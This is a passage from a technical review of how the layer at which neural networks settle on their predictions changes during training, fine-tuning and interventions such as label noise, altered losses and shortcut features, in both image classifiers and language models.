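A falling accuracy in the early layers does limit how many images can settle there. An image can settle by layer l only if the probe at that layer agrees with the output. If the probe is right on a share a of the images and the output is right on a larger share b, the two must disagree on at least b − a of the images. Therefore,

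share settled by layer l ≤ 1 − (b − a).

Suppose that at epoch 5 an early probe is right on 50 percent of images and the output is right on 60 percent. At most 90 percent of the images could then have settled by the probe's layer. If the probe's accuracy later falls to 40 percent while the output's rises to 85 percent, that limit drops to 55 percent. If the true share was above 55 percent at epoch 5, some images must have moved deeper. The lower limit alone doesn't prove that any did, because the true share could have been below 55 percent all along.

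### What each study counts

Each study measures something different, so their results do not necessarily conflict. The X-ray study implies that average depth rises during training among the images for which it is defined, effective depth starts at its maximum and ends low, and the tunnel's boundary hardly moves.

| Measurement | What it describes | What it compares the layers with | Result during training |
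|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction depth in X-rays | number of images at each depth | later probes at the same epoch | early peaks steady, peak at layer 88 grows |
| Class-center accuracy | all training images together | true label | top layers become separable at about the same epoch |
| Tunnel development | weights and hidden states of each layer | no answer at all | split appears early and stays roughly constant |
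| Two-class separability | a set of airplanes and automobiles | true label | all layers improve |
| Linear probes in vision transformers | a whole dataset | true label | early layers lose some accuracy late in training |

The 100 invented X-rays show how a reported rise in depth and a reported fall can both be correct. The example assumes that an image is closest to its own class center from its settling layer onward, and that the 40 undefined images start out closest to the wrong center at every layer. After the first epoch, the error is at least 40 percent at every layer, so with a tolerance of 5 percent the effective depth is 121. At the end of training, it is 88, because the last 40 images are not closest to their own centers until that layer. Effective depth has fallen by 33 layers, while the average prediction depth of the defined images has risen from 4 to 37.6, even though no settled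 image changed its settling layer in the steady history.

The studies also differ in whether they use the true label. Baldock and colleagues considered comparing their probes with the true class but chose the predicted class instead. This choice can reverse the direction of a change that begins before the image is learned, as with the bird that an early checkpoint classified as a cat.

Even where the two kinds of measurement agree about a finished network, many individual images could settle later than the boundary measured for the whole dataset. Suppose a network is right on 90 percent of images and the probe at the start of the tunnel is right on 88.2 percent, which is 98 percent of the network's accuracy. The two could give the same answer for as many as 98.2 percent of the images or, with several classes, for as few as 78.2 percent. Some of the images on which they agree might also change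 class again in a later layer. So a fifth of the images could still be unsettled at the start of the tunnel, and the layers at which they settle could change during training without shifting the boundary.

Murali and colleagues had to compute a depth for each X-ray at each stage to draw their histograms, so they came close to tracking individual images. Labeling those depths by image would show whether the X-rays at layer 4 in the first epoch were still there at the end.

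## Language models measured across training checkpoints

Open language models such as Pythia and OLMo have public checkpoints from throughout pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A researcher could use them to record the layer at which a given token settles at every checkpoint, but none of the studies described here does this. They report averages over many tokens or questions, and most measure something related to the settling layer rather than the layer itself.

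Three studies measured the layers of language models at several training checkpoints. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how closely each layer resembles the last layer. Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), in *Triple Phase Transitions*, looked for the layers where a logit lens gives correct exam answers. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each layer contributes to predicting the next token.

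| Study | Models and training steps | Readout | Refitted at each checkpoint? | Reference answer | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Pythia 12B, several stages up to step 143,000 | similarity to the last layer | nothing to fit | checkpoint's own last layer | middle layers become less like the last |
| Nakagi and colleagues | OLMo-2 (28 checkpoints, steps 150 to 928,646), OLMo-0724 (23, steps 1,000 to 649,650), LLM-jp (27, steps 1 to 300,000) | logit lens | nothing to fit | correct answer | accuracy jumps in upper layers only |
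| He and Su | Pythia 1B, steps 0 to 143,000 | linear regression | yes | actual next token | every layer comes to add more, in equal proportion |

### Similarity to the last layer in Pythia 12B

Wei and colleagues wanted to know how many layers a model could skip without changing its output. Their basic measure is the cosine similarity between the hidden states after layer l and after the last layer, L:

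Sₗ = (hₗ · h_L) / (‖hₗ‖ · ‖h_L‖).

It equals 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They also used two variants, one that compares the token scores from a logit lens and another that compares the ten highest-ranked tokens.

At early checkpoints of Pythia 12B, similarity rose roughly linearly from layer to layer. At the end of training (step 143,000), it stayed low through the middle layers and rose mainly near the top. Wei and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining concentrates the decision in the final layers, which makes early exit less reliable.

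To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose a hypothetical 36-layer model can exit once the similarity reaches 0.6. If similarity rises linearly from 0 to 1 across the layers, the model can exit at layer 22. If similarity instead stays at 0.3 up to layer 30 and then rises linearly to 1 at the last layer, the model can't exit until layer 33.

Of the pretraining results covered here, this one is the closest to a measured change in settling depth, and it suggests that settling moves deeper during training. But it could have other causes. Wei and colleagues don't specify which of their three measures they used for the Pythia curves. If they compared hidden states, the two outsized dimensions that Belrose and colleagues found in the finished Pythia 12B would largely determine the cosine similarity. Growth in those dimensions during training could have changed the curve's shape without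 any token settling later. If Wei and colleagues used the lens scores, the logit lens may have become worse at decoding the middle layers.

The reference answer also changes during training, as it did for the bird that an early checkpoint classified as a cat. The model may have replaced easy answers such as "the" with harder ones such as "star," which would make the average settling layer deeper even if the answers that stayed the same still settled at the same layers.

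Wei and colleagues also compared finished models from different generations, but these models differ in design and data as well as in the amount of training, so they can't replace checkpoints of a single model. Each model received a score that is high if its early layers already resemble the last one. Llama2-7B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 0.52, and Llama3-8B, which trained on 15 trillion, scored 0.46, which fits the idea that more training leads to later settling. But the score rose from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.51 for its successor, Qwen3-8B. Wei and colleagues also warn that Pythia gives only a partial view of how training affects early exit.

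### Readable answers and fixed answers

Nakagi and colleagues applied the logit lens to three models with 32 layers and about 7 billion weights each. At every checkpoint and layer, they counted how often the lens's top token was the correct answer to a benchmark question. They mainly studied the similarity between language models and human brain activity, and used the lens to choose which layers to examine more closely.

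The models' accuracy rose in two jumps. The first came after roughly 1 to 10 billion training tokens, when the models began to answer in the required format, such as a single letter. Accuracy then levelled off until about 300 billion tokens, when the models began to solve the questions. Nakagi and colleagues could see the transition with the lens only from layer 22 upward in OLMo-2, layer 28 in OLMo-0724 and layer 20 in LLM-jp. They don't report whether these boundaries moved between the two jumps.

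Nakagi and colleagues also fitted a linear model at each layer that related the answer labels to the activity of that layer's neurons. The change in this measure was visible from layer 19 in OLMo-2, layer 25 in OLMo-0724 and layer 19 in LLM-jp. So information about the answer was building up one to three layers below where the logit lens could decode the right letter.

Neither readout measures where the model's own answer became fixed. The lens can become more accurate at a layer during training even as fewer of the model's answers have settled by that layer. Suppose an early checkpoint answers "A" to nearly every multiple-choice question. The lens at layer 24 and the output are then both right 25 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the answers might have settled by that layer. At a later checkpoint, the lens is right on 50 percent of the questions and the output on 65 percent. Because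 of this 15-point gap, at most 85 percent of the answers can have settled by layer 24, by the same limit as for the vision transformers.

Probes for other kinds of information can stop showing changes early in training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) covers the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. From about step 4,000, the probes were highly accurate at every layer, but the amount of noise in the hidden states needed to make them fail kept changing, and did so differently across layers. Tracking only the first layer with an accurate probe would have shown no change after step 4,000.

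That noise tolerance resembles the margins in the image studies. It measures how robustly a layer encodes the information, which accuracy alone can't show once it is close to its maximum. It doesn't locate the settling layer, because a layer can encode grammatical information very robustly long before the next-word prediction settles.

### How much each layer adds

He and Su gave every token in the vocabulary its index number and used linear regression to predict the next token's number from the hidden state at each layer. They define the prediction residual as

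PR = Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x is the number of the actual next token, x̂ is the regression's prediction and x̄ is the average number. A PR of 1 means the hidden state is no help, and a PR of 0 means the prediction is perfect.

In the finished models, PR fell by about the same factor at each layer:

PRₗ ≈ ρˡ⁻¹ · PR₁,

where ρ is a number slightly below 1. He and Su found this pattern in a wide range of models, with correlations between log PR and the layer number of −0.98 or stronger.

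They also tracked the pattern through the training of Pythia 1B. At random initialization, PR sometimes rose with depth, meaning that the upper layers held less usable information about the next token than the lower ones. The constant ratio had appeared by about step 8,000. After that, ρ kept falling until the model converged, so each layer removed a larger share of the remaining residual.

What this implies for depth is easiest to see with numbers. In a 16-layer model, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the last layer's PR from about 86 percent of the first layer's to about 74 percent. But layer 8 comes after 7 of the 15 equal steps in both cases. The layers do more work in total, and they divide it in the same way. By this measure, the network's halfway point doesn't move once the pattern has appeared. (A later section works out what a constant ratio would mean for the settling of single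 examples.)

This result and the Pythia 12B curves can both be right, though they seem to conflict because the middle layers of Pythia 12B came to look less like the last one. He and Su fit a new regression at each layer, which can find information in whatever form that layer holds it, whereas a comparison with the last layer detects only information already in its final form. So middle layers could make the next token easier to predict while remaining quite unlike the output. The models also differ 12-fold in size, so the two results aren't exactly comparable.

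The index numbers are a weakness because tokens with neighboring numbers may be unrelated. The usual way of building a vocabulary also tends to give common pieces of text low numbers, so a falling PR might partly mean that the hidden state shows more clearly whether the next token will be a common one. The improvement can also be small, far short of locating a final answer. He and Su report a ρ of about 0.993 for GPT-1, so after 12 layers the residual is still 93 percent of its value at the first layer.

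### Lower layers stabilize first

*Layer by Layer* (2025) measures the hidden states in several Pythia checkpoints without decoding an answer from them. The lowest layers changed very little after the first phase of training, which the paper relates to the hypothesis that early layers mainly assemble tokens into words and then stay relatively fixed. The largest changes came in the middle layers, where the hidden states of a text's tokens steadily became less varied (lower prompt entropy) and the path from one token's hidden state to the next became smoother.

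Stable lower layers would limit how far an example's settling layer could move toward the input. Suppose the lens decodes the hidden state at layer 3 as "girl" and the model's lasting answer is "star." If neither that hidden state nor the output matrix changes again, the lens will always give "girl" at layer 3, and the example can never settle at layer 3 or below. Its settling layer could still move from 9 to 4. The evidence does not establish that hidden states stop changing, because summary measures such as entropy can stay constant while individual hidden states change.

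The output matrix changes too, at least early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks this matrix's features, the directions it uses to turn hidden states into token scores. In Pythia 160M and 1B, the matrix reorganized between steps 512 and about 1,600, as some features that had been strong near the start faded. A logit-lens reading could change over that period even if the hidden state didn't, which adds to the mismatch between lenses and checkpoints described in an earlier section.

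The same paper shows how much the choice of checkpoints can affect a result. In one analysis of Pythia 1B, about 24 percent of the features peaked early and then faded. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 percent. OLMo-2 7B seemed to have few such features, but its available checkpoints begin at step 150. So if settling layers appeared to fall in Pythia but stay level in OLMo, one would have to check that both sets of checkpoints began equally early before concluding that the models differ.

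### Which layers the output depends on

Instead of using a lens, researchers can interfere with a layer and observe the output. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) bypassed blocks, the repeated layers of a transformer, at checkpoints from five pretraining runs. The blocks' order of importance was similar at nearby checkpoints. The large changes between checkpoints occurred at a minority of blocks and tended to recur on different kinds of text.

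This does not support the idea that the whole computation moves up or down the network during training, but the layer at which an individual answer settles could still change. For example, layer 2 might gather information about neighboring words that every later layer needs. It could then remain the most important block throughout training even if the layer at which "star" settles moved from 9 to 7.

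Results for factual recall are less stable. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) estimates how much each feed-forward layer contributes when a model retrieves a fact. These layers process each token separately. The paper compares OLMo with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

In OLMoE, the relative importance of the layers was nearly fixed early in training. Its stability score between steps 10,000 and 600,000 was 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. OLMo scored 0.54, and the importance of its layers was still shifting noticeably at the end of that period. The paper attributes the difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, but one pair of models is weak evidence for that. The OLMo result means that the layers involved in retrieving a fact can keep changing long after the model has begun to learn facts, but it doesn't show whether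 the model settles on the retrieved word at an earlier or later layer.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examines how OLMo-2 7B retrieves facts stated in the prompt, using ten checkpoints from 5 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens plus the released model. Early in pretraining, the model's representation of a question came to reflect the order in which the prompt had mentioned people. Only later could the model use this order to find the right fact. The researchers also transferred hidden states between prompts at every second block. The depths at which the transfer affected the answer shifted throughout training and were the last of these measurements to stabilize.

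Of the interventions described here, this one bears most directly on where an answer is decided, because it tests which depths control the answer. It also shows that a model can organize information in its lasting form well before it settles on the layers that use it. The profile is an average over pairs of prompts, though. Because early checkpoints often answered in whole sentences, the researchers scored whichever stated fact an answer named. That approach wouldn't work when measuring the layer at which the first output token settles, since the first word of a sentence may settle at quite a different depth from the fact.

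*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) reports that the effect of intervening on selected concepts shifted toward later layers during training. The researchers measured this effect on the model at six layers and eight checkpoints. In the Pythia models, the effect grew as training went on (rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00) and was nearly the same at every layer. In OLMo, it was also larger at later layers. The share of the total effect from later layers increased over training.

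That agrees in direction with Wei and colleagues' result. However, the letter experiments in an earlier section suggested that an intervention near the top leaves fewer layers to repair the damage. If the layers above an intervention in an early layer became better at repairing its damage during training, the effect would seem to move upward even if no answer settled at a later layer.

### Models that learn when to stop

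In a looped language model, the same layers run several times, so depth means the number of passes. Some of these models learn a rule for stopping early. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports experiments on small versions of the looped model Ouro, with 160 million weights and at most four passes. In one version, the usual stopping point switched suddenly between the fourth pass and the third during pretraining.

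The paper explains that the exit probabilities were spread out, with most of their weight on passes 3 and 4, which made the stopping point sensitive to the threshold. Suppose a model stops once its total exit probability reaches 0.50. If the total after the third pass is 0.49 for most tokens, those tokens continue to the fourth. If it rises to 0.51, they stop after the third, and the average exit depth drops by almost a whole pass even though the model has barely changed. In another version, which applied its training constraint across all tokens together, the exit depths changed more naturally.

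*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) compares three looped models that differ only in the numbers of passes used in pretraining. When researchers stop such a model early, its token scores may be on the wrong scale, which makes it look less capable at that depth than it is. In the model trained at a single depth, this measurement error accounted for a steadily growing share of the apparent benefit of extra passes during training. In another of the models, the share stayed close to zero.

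Whether this changes the settling layer depends on how settling is defined. Suppose "star" has a score of 2 and "girl" a score of 0, which gives "star" a probability of 0.88. Halving both scores lowers that probability to 0.73, a divergence of about 0.10 bits between the two distributions, but "star" remains the top token. A settling layer defined by the top token would stay the same, while one defined by a divergence threshold could move several layers even though the answer hasn't changed.

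### After pretraining

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a narrower set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. The model keeps the same layers and usually the same vocabulary, which makes it convenient to compare the depth at which examples are resolved before and after.

Wei and colleagues compared the base version of Qwen3-4B with an instruction-tuned version. In the tuned model, the scores from the middle layers came to resemble the final scores at a deeper layer than in the base model. The researchers attribute this to instruction tuning, which directly trains the final output.

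*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found almost no change in an older family, Qwen2.5, between base models and versions that were instruction-tuned or distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled versions were trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. One of the paper's measures is the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output drops below half its highest value. The paper calls this layer the effective depth, a term that image studies define differently, using class centers.

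| Test | 14B base | 14B instruct | 14B distilled | 32B base | 32B instruct | 32B distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 40 | 41 | 39 | 57 | 58 | 55 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 42 | 42 | 41 | 59 | 58 | 57 |

The 14B models have 48 layers and the 32B models have 64. Instruction tuning moved the halfway point by at most one layer, and distillation moved it toward the input by up to two layers. Distillation had the opposite effect in *Dancing Tokens*, where a distilled version of Llama settled deeper than the original, though on different text.

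The smaller models are less informative. The 1.5B and 7B base models are specialized for mathematics, so the ordinary instruction-tuned models weren't trained from them. In the distilled 1.5B model, the measure gave layer 1 on GSM8K, compared with layer 22 in its base model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable.

The halfway rule may also hide a change, because the threshold is half of each model's own highest divergence. If that highest divergence is 12 bits in a base model and 16 bits in the tuned one, the base model has to fall below 6 bits but the tuned model only below 8. The tuned model could therefore have a higher divergence at every layer and still fall below its threshold at the same layer as the base model. So the Qwen2.5 figures are good evidence against a large shift in the average depth, but they don't rule out the delay that Wei and colleagues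 saw, or the possibility that some tokens moved deeper while others moved shallower.

None of the studies described here measures the same tokens before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it text to imitate. DeepSeek-R1 itself went through reinforcement learning, but its distilled students learned from text it generated.

He and Su found their constant ratio in several chat and instruction-tuned models, including Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3 Instruct, as well as in the corresponding base models. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to change how evenly the work is divided among the layers. For the reasons given above, individual answers could still become final at an earlier or later layer.

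The tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues transferred from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B added at most 0.3 bits per byte of divergence, which shows that the two models hold information in similar coordinates. They could still hold different information at the same layer. If the hidden state at layer 20 represents "girl" in LLaMA and "star" in Vicuna, a lens that works perfectly on both will decode "girl" from one and "star" from the other. A change in the settling layer may therefore reflect a real difference between the models rather than an error in the lens.

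The added divergence of 0.3 bits per byte also doesn't guarantee that the old lens would give the right settling layers for Vicuna. A token is several bytes long, so the added divergence could exceed one bit per token. Even a tiny divergence can change the top word when two candidates are nearly tied. If the model gives "star" a probability of 0.51 and "girl" 0.49, and the lens reverses these probabilities, the divergence is only about 0.001 bits, but the lens's top word is wrong. A much larger divergence can leave the top word unchanged. If the model gives "star" 0.99 and the lens gives it 0.80, with the rest going to "girl" in both cases, the divergence is about 0.26 bits.

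## Experiments that change the labels, the loss or the features

None of the measurements described so far altered the training. Researchers can also change it, for example by giving images wrong labels, changing the loss function (the error that training reduces) or adding a feature that makes the task easy. If an altered network resolves its examples at different layers from an ordinary one, and nothing else differs, the alteration must be the cause.

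Depth can rise or fall during training and still end at the same value, as it did for the three photographs. Nearly all the experiments below compare finished networks, so they can detect a change in final depth but not a change in how depth developed during training.

### Randomly labeled images

Baldock and colleagues randomized 40 percent of the training labels in CIFAR10, kept the new labels fixed, and trained a VGG16 on this data five times. They then compared how the network's outputs changed over the training steps with how the predictions of nearest-neighbor probes changed through the layers of the trained network.

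The curves had much the same shape. Early in training, the network assigned mislabeled images to their original classes, so it classified a photograph of a bird labeled "truck" as "bird". It began to output the random labels only later. In the finished network, probes in the early layers also gave the original classes, and probes in later layers gave the random labels.

This is stronger evidence than the correlations from ordinary training, because the images given wrong labels were chosen at random. They were, on average, as clear as the others, so they must have settled late because of their labels rather than blur or clutter.

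However, the nearest-neighbor readout makes mislabeled images almost certain to settle late. If the lower layers group birds together and 40 percent of the labels are wrong, about 18 of a bird's 30 nearest neighbors will be labeled "bird." The other 12 will be divided among nine classes, so only one or two will be labeled "truck." A bird mislabeled "truck" can therefore be read out as "truck" only after the network has moved it away from the other birds and in among images labeled "truck." The layer at which a mislabeled image settles thus depends on how far up the network images stay grouped by appearance.

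The wrong labels changed the final depth. Baldock and colleagues didn't probe earlier checkpoints in this experiment, so we can only guess from their two curves how the depth changed during training. If the early network recognized the photograph as "bird" within a few layers, the photograph's settling layer must have moved deeper when the output changed to "truck." Because the answer would have changed too, this wouldn't show that a settling layer moves while the answer stays the same.

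### Corrupted labels and the layers they need

Galanti and colleagues trained ten-layer convolutional networks with different shares of random labels and measured the effective depth at the end.

| Dataset | Corrupted labels | Tolerance | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 2% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% or 25% | 2% | 6 |
| MNIST | none | 1% | 5 |
| MNIST | 2% | 1% | 10 |

The jump on MNIST from 5 to 10, the highest value the measure can take in that network, could involve very few images. Effective depth compares each layer with the labels used in training, including the wrong ones. Suppose 2 percent of the labels are wrong and layer 5 places every digit closest to the center of its true class. The error at layer 5 is then 2 percent, which exceeds the tolerance of 1 percent, so layer 5 doesn't qualify. The effective depth is instead the layer at which the network has fitted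 at least half of the wrong labels, so the jump could come from 1 percent of the images.

The same paper offers some support for this reading. On test images, class-center classifiers at the intermediate layers tended to be more robust to corrupted labels than the full network. That would make sense if the middle layers still grouped digits mainly by appearance.

Another of the paper's experiments bears on whether a network needs more layers to fit wrong labels. Galanti and colleagues trained a network on a clean part of the data and measured its effective depth. They then corrupted some labels in a second part of the same size and trained new networks on both parts. The new networks had only about as many layers as the clean network's effective depth. The researchers repeated this for 15 combinations of data and corruption, training five networks each time and keeping the best. They report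 bounds on test error, from which one can work out how often the shallow networks succeeded.

| Dataset | Corrupted labels in the second part | Combinations in which the shallow networks were deep enough |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 100% |
| MNIST | 7.5% | 40% |
| MNIST | 10% | 0% |
| Fashion MNIST | 5% | 100% |
| Fashion MNIST | 15% | 60% |
| Fashion MNIST | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | about 27% |
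| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 20% |

This test limits the layers that are available, so it gives better evidence of the depth a task needs than a measurement inside a large network can. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the shallow networks could fit a few wrong labels but not many. The networks with 5 percent corruption trained on just as many images and always succeeded, so the extra data can't explain the failures.

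A shallow network also has fewer weights, though, and memorizing arbitrary labels requires enough weights. Galanti and colleagues kept layer width fixed, so widening the layers might have helped the networks memorize the labels as much as adding layers did. Training shallow, wide networks with the same number of weights as deep, narrow ones would separate the effect of depth from the effect of the number of weights.

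These are again differences in depth at the end of training. Galanti and colleagues plotted each layer's accuracy throughout training with corrupted labels, but calculated the effective depth only for trained networks.

### Where networks store memorized labels

A network can learn to output "truck" for a particular bird photograph only by memorizing it. Because such images settle late, many researchers concluded that the early layers of a network generalize while the later ones memorize. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) cite further support from Stephenson and colleagues (2021), who reported that image classifiers memorize wrong labels abruptly, in late layers and late in training, and that restoring the final layers' earlier weights undid the memorization.

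Maini, Mozer and colleagues dispute this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on images with 10 percent of the labels wrong, and looked for the layers responsible for fitting the wrong labels.

They first examined gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. No layer stood out as receiving more of its adjustment from mislabeled images than from clean ones. In total, the mislabeled tenth of the data contributed about as much as the other nine tenths, or roughly nine times as much per image. The two groups' average gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. For most of the time that a ResNet-9 was learning the wrong labels, their cosine similarity was below −0.75 at every layer.

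Next, they took a finished network and replaced one layer's weights with that layer's weights from an earlier epoch. During training, the network had given fewer than 20 percent of the mislabeled images their assigned wrong labels until epoch 30. Yet replacing a final layer's weights with those from before epoch 30 did little harm to the finished network's memory of these labels. The layers that mattered most for mislabeled images differed between architectures and were also the most important for clean images.

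In one test, they reset a single layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labeled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without them. So none of these layers can have been the only place where the network stored the wrong labels.

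Maini and colleagues then found that disabling around five neurons or channels was often enough to change the network's answer for a memorized image. These neurons and channels were scattered over several layers. They also designed a training method that reserves certain neurons for memorization. Switching those neurons off reduced the share of mislabeled images to which the network gave their wrong training labels from 100 to 0.1 percent on MNIST, and from 99 to 3 percent on CIFAR-10. This result shows that training can confine memorization to chosen neurons, but not that ordinary training does so.

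Mislabeled images may settle late even if the late layers don't store their labels. Suppose a few neurons in layer 4 respond to an unusual speckle in the photograph of the bird. Their signal is at first too weak to change the photograph's nearest neighbors, so the probes still predict "bird." Later layers amplify the signal, and from layer 12 onward the probes predict "truck." The photograph settles at layer 12, but the weights that single it out are in layer 4. Retraining layer 12 on clean images might not remove the memory, because amplifying such signals could also be useful for other photographs. The settling layer is where a prediction becomes readable and stable, whereas the experiments of Maini and colleagues concern where the network stores the information behind it.

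The conflict with Stephenson and colleagues might also be smaller than it looks. According to Dankers and Titov, that study reset the final layers to their weights from earlier in training, while Maini and colleagues replaced one layer or block at a time. If several late layers hold overlapping parts of a memory, replacing all of them could erase it even though replacing just one would not.

Dankers and Titov fine-tuned four 12-layer language models on 12 text classification tasks, with 15 percent of the labels wrong. To test groups of layers directly, they then replaced between 1 and 12 consecutive layers, either with layers from a model trained on the correct labels or with layers retrained on clean examples.

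Changing one layer usually made the model forget fewer than 15 percent of the wrong labels, which agrees with Maini and colleagues. In the two cases that Dankers and Titov examine most closely, completely reversing the memorization required changing 7 to 10 layers. The early layers mattered most for judging whether one text implies another. The very first layers and some in the middle mattered most for judging film reviews.

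Dankers and Titov also tested their methods on models in which they knew where memorization occurred, because they had allowed only two chosen layers to learn the task with wrong labels. Swapping layers and retraining layers were both very accurate ways to identify the chosen layers. Methods based on gradients and probes ranked a correct layer first only slightly more than 60 percent of the time. The retraining experiment of Maini and colleagues therefore deserves more weight than their comparison of gradients. However, Dankers and Titov used a different gradient measure, and they caution that success in this artificial setting doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

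Dankers and Titov tracked how the hidden states of mislabeled texts moved relative to each class's average. These states shifted gradually across the layers toward the classes the texts had been mislabeled as. The better a model generalized on a task, the more its deeper layers contributed to memorization, which may be one reason studies of different tasks have disagreed.

Neither study followed the settling layer during training. Maini and colleagues inserted weights from earlier epochs into a finished network, which does not measure depth at those epochs. Their results therefore limit what one can infer from final depth but do not show how that depth arose.

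### A loss that stops rewarding confidence

Images that settle late tend to have small output margins. To see what happens when margins shrink, Baldock and colleagues changed the way they trained VGG16. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a network for greater confidence after its answer is already right. They replaced it with a zero-margin hinge loss,

loss = Σ max(0, zⱼ − z_y), summed over every class j other than y,

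where z_y is the score of the correct class. (The paper prints the difference the other way around, which would penalize correct answers.) The loss is zero as soon as the correct class is ahead by any amount. If "horse" leads "deer" by 0.0002 and "horse" is correct, the hinge loss is 0, so training has no reason to increase the lead. The cross-entropy loss is still about 0.69, almost the same as for a coin toss.

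They also made the training steps smoother by using a very small learning rate and all the training images at every step instead of batches of 256. To limit the computation, they trained on only 4,096 images, half horses and half deer. They tried each change separately and both together.

| Loss | Training steps | Accuracy | Average output margin | Classes form clusters only in the last layers? |
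|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | small batches, larger learning rate | 87.6% | 16 | no |
| Cross-entropy | all images, tiny learning rate | 86.7% | 11 | no |
| Hinge | small batches, larger learning rate | 83.9% | 0.06 | no |
| Hinge | all images, tiny learning rate | 69.5% | 0.0002 | yes |

With both changes, the margin fell by a factor of about 80,000 and the training images formed accurate clusters only in the last layers. Baldock and colleagues didn't report prediction depths for these networks, but clustering this late implies that many images were resolved near the output.

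The margin may not be the cause of late clusters. Changing only the loss reduced the margin more than 250-fold without producing them, so a much smaller margin isn't enough by itself. The margin also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing the output layer's weights by 80,000 would shrink a margin of 16 to 0.0002 without changing any hidden state below that layer or the predictions of the probes there.

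The network with both changes had also learned much less than the others. Its accuracy was 69.5 percent on a task where guessing gives 50 percent, and its nearest-neighbor probes did only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. Its lower layers may have separated the classes poorly because training had hardly improved them. Baldock and colleagues acknowledge that many unknown factors could contribute, and say they are only reporting the intervention and its outcome.

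The experiment therefore shows that a change in training can greatly increase the depth at which the trained network resolves examples, but it doesn't isolate the reason. A fairer comparison would use networks of equal accuracy and divide each margin by the typical size of the network's scores. Probing the networks at several checkpoints would also show whether the ordinary network started with late clusters and lost them, or never had them.

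### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the real task. Murali and colleagues added one to KMNIST, a dataset of small images of Japanese characters in ten classes, by placing a white patch on each image at a position that depended on its class. They then trained one VGG16 on these images and another on the originals.

The average prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. The network trained with the patch classified about 8 percent of the original test images correctly, compared with about 98 percent for the other network. A heat map showed that the patch was the main influence on the first layer of the network trained with it.

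Since the researchers added the patch themselves, the cause of the lower final depth is clear. But the network's images settled earlier because it had learned the easier task of finding a patch instead of recognizing characters. The result doesn't mean that training had made character recognition itself shallower.

Murali and colleagues looked for the same effect in chest X-rays, where the shortcut is the drain used to treat a collapsed lung. The average depth was 53.43 when all patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 75.33 when none of them did. The healthy patients were the same in both sets. This difference is harder to interpret than the one on KMNIST because doctors don't give drains at random. Patients with drains may have had more severe or more visible disease, so their X-rays might have settled at a shallower depth even without the drains.

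Another experiment kept the same subject matter and varied only how closely the background matched the label. In one training set, 90 percent of the pictures showed cows on grass or birds on water. In another, each animal appeared equally often on both backgrounds. When a ResNet-18 was trained on the first set, many images settled at layer 1, and the network correctly classified only 59.9 percent of test pictures with switched backgrounds. With the balanced set, images settled at later layers and that accuracy rose to 80.2 percent. The agreement between background and label thus seems to have lowered the final depth, although the paper does not report by how much.

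Networks rely on only some of the shortcuts available to them. To find out which ones, Murali and colleagues joined pairs of images, one above the other. In training, either half was enough to predict the label. They treated the top half as the shortcut and blacked it out at test time, so a network that had relied on it would have to guess between two classes. The table shows the average depth for each kind of image, measured on its own, and the average accuracy over four runs.

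| Top half (depth) | Bottom half (depth) | Accuracy with the top half blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (6.8) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5) | 98.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with a patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.78% |

In the first five rows, the ResNet-18 relied on whichever half had the lower depth. In the last row, results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points), and the network used the patch after some random starts and the digit after others. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small gap in depth, about one layer.

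The depth of a feature in one network helps predict whether another network will use it, but that doesn't mean networks choose features because those features need fewer layers. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly a feature appears in the input. They built inputs with two features, both simple enough for a single linear layer to read. One predicted the label 90 percent of the time and the other 85 percent. When they made the less reliable feature 64 times as strong, networks with several layers relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, and this bias grew with the number of layers.

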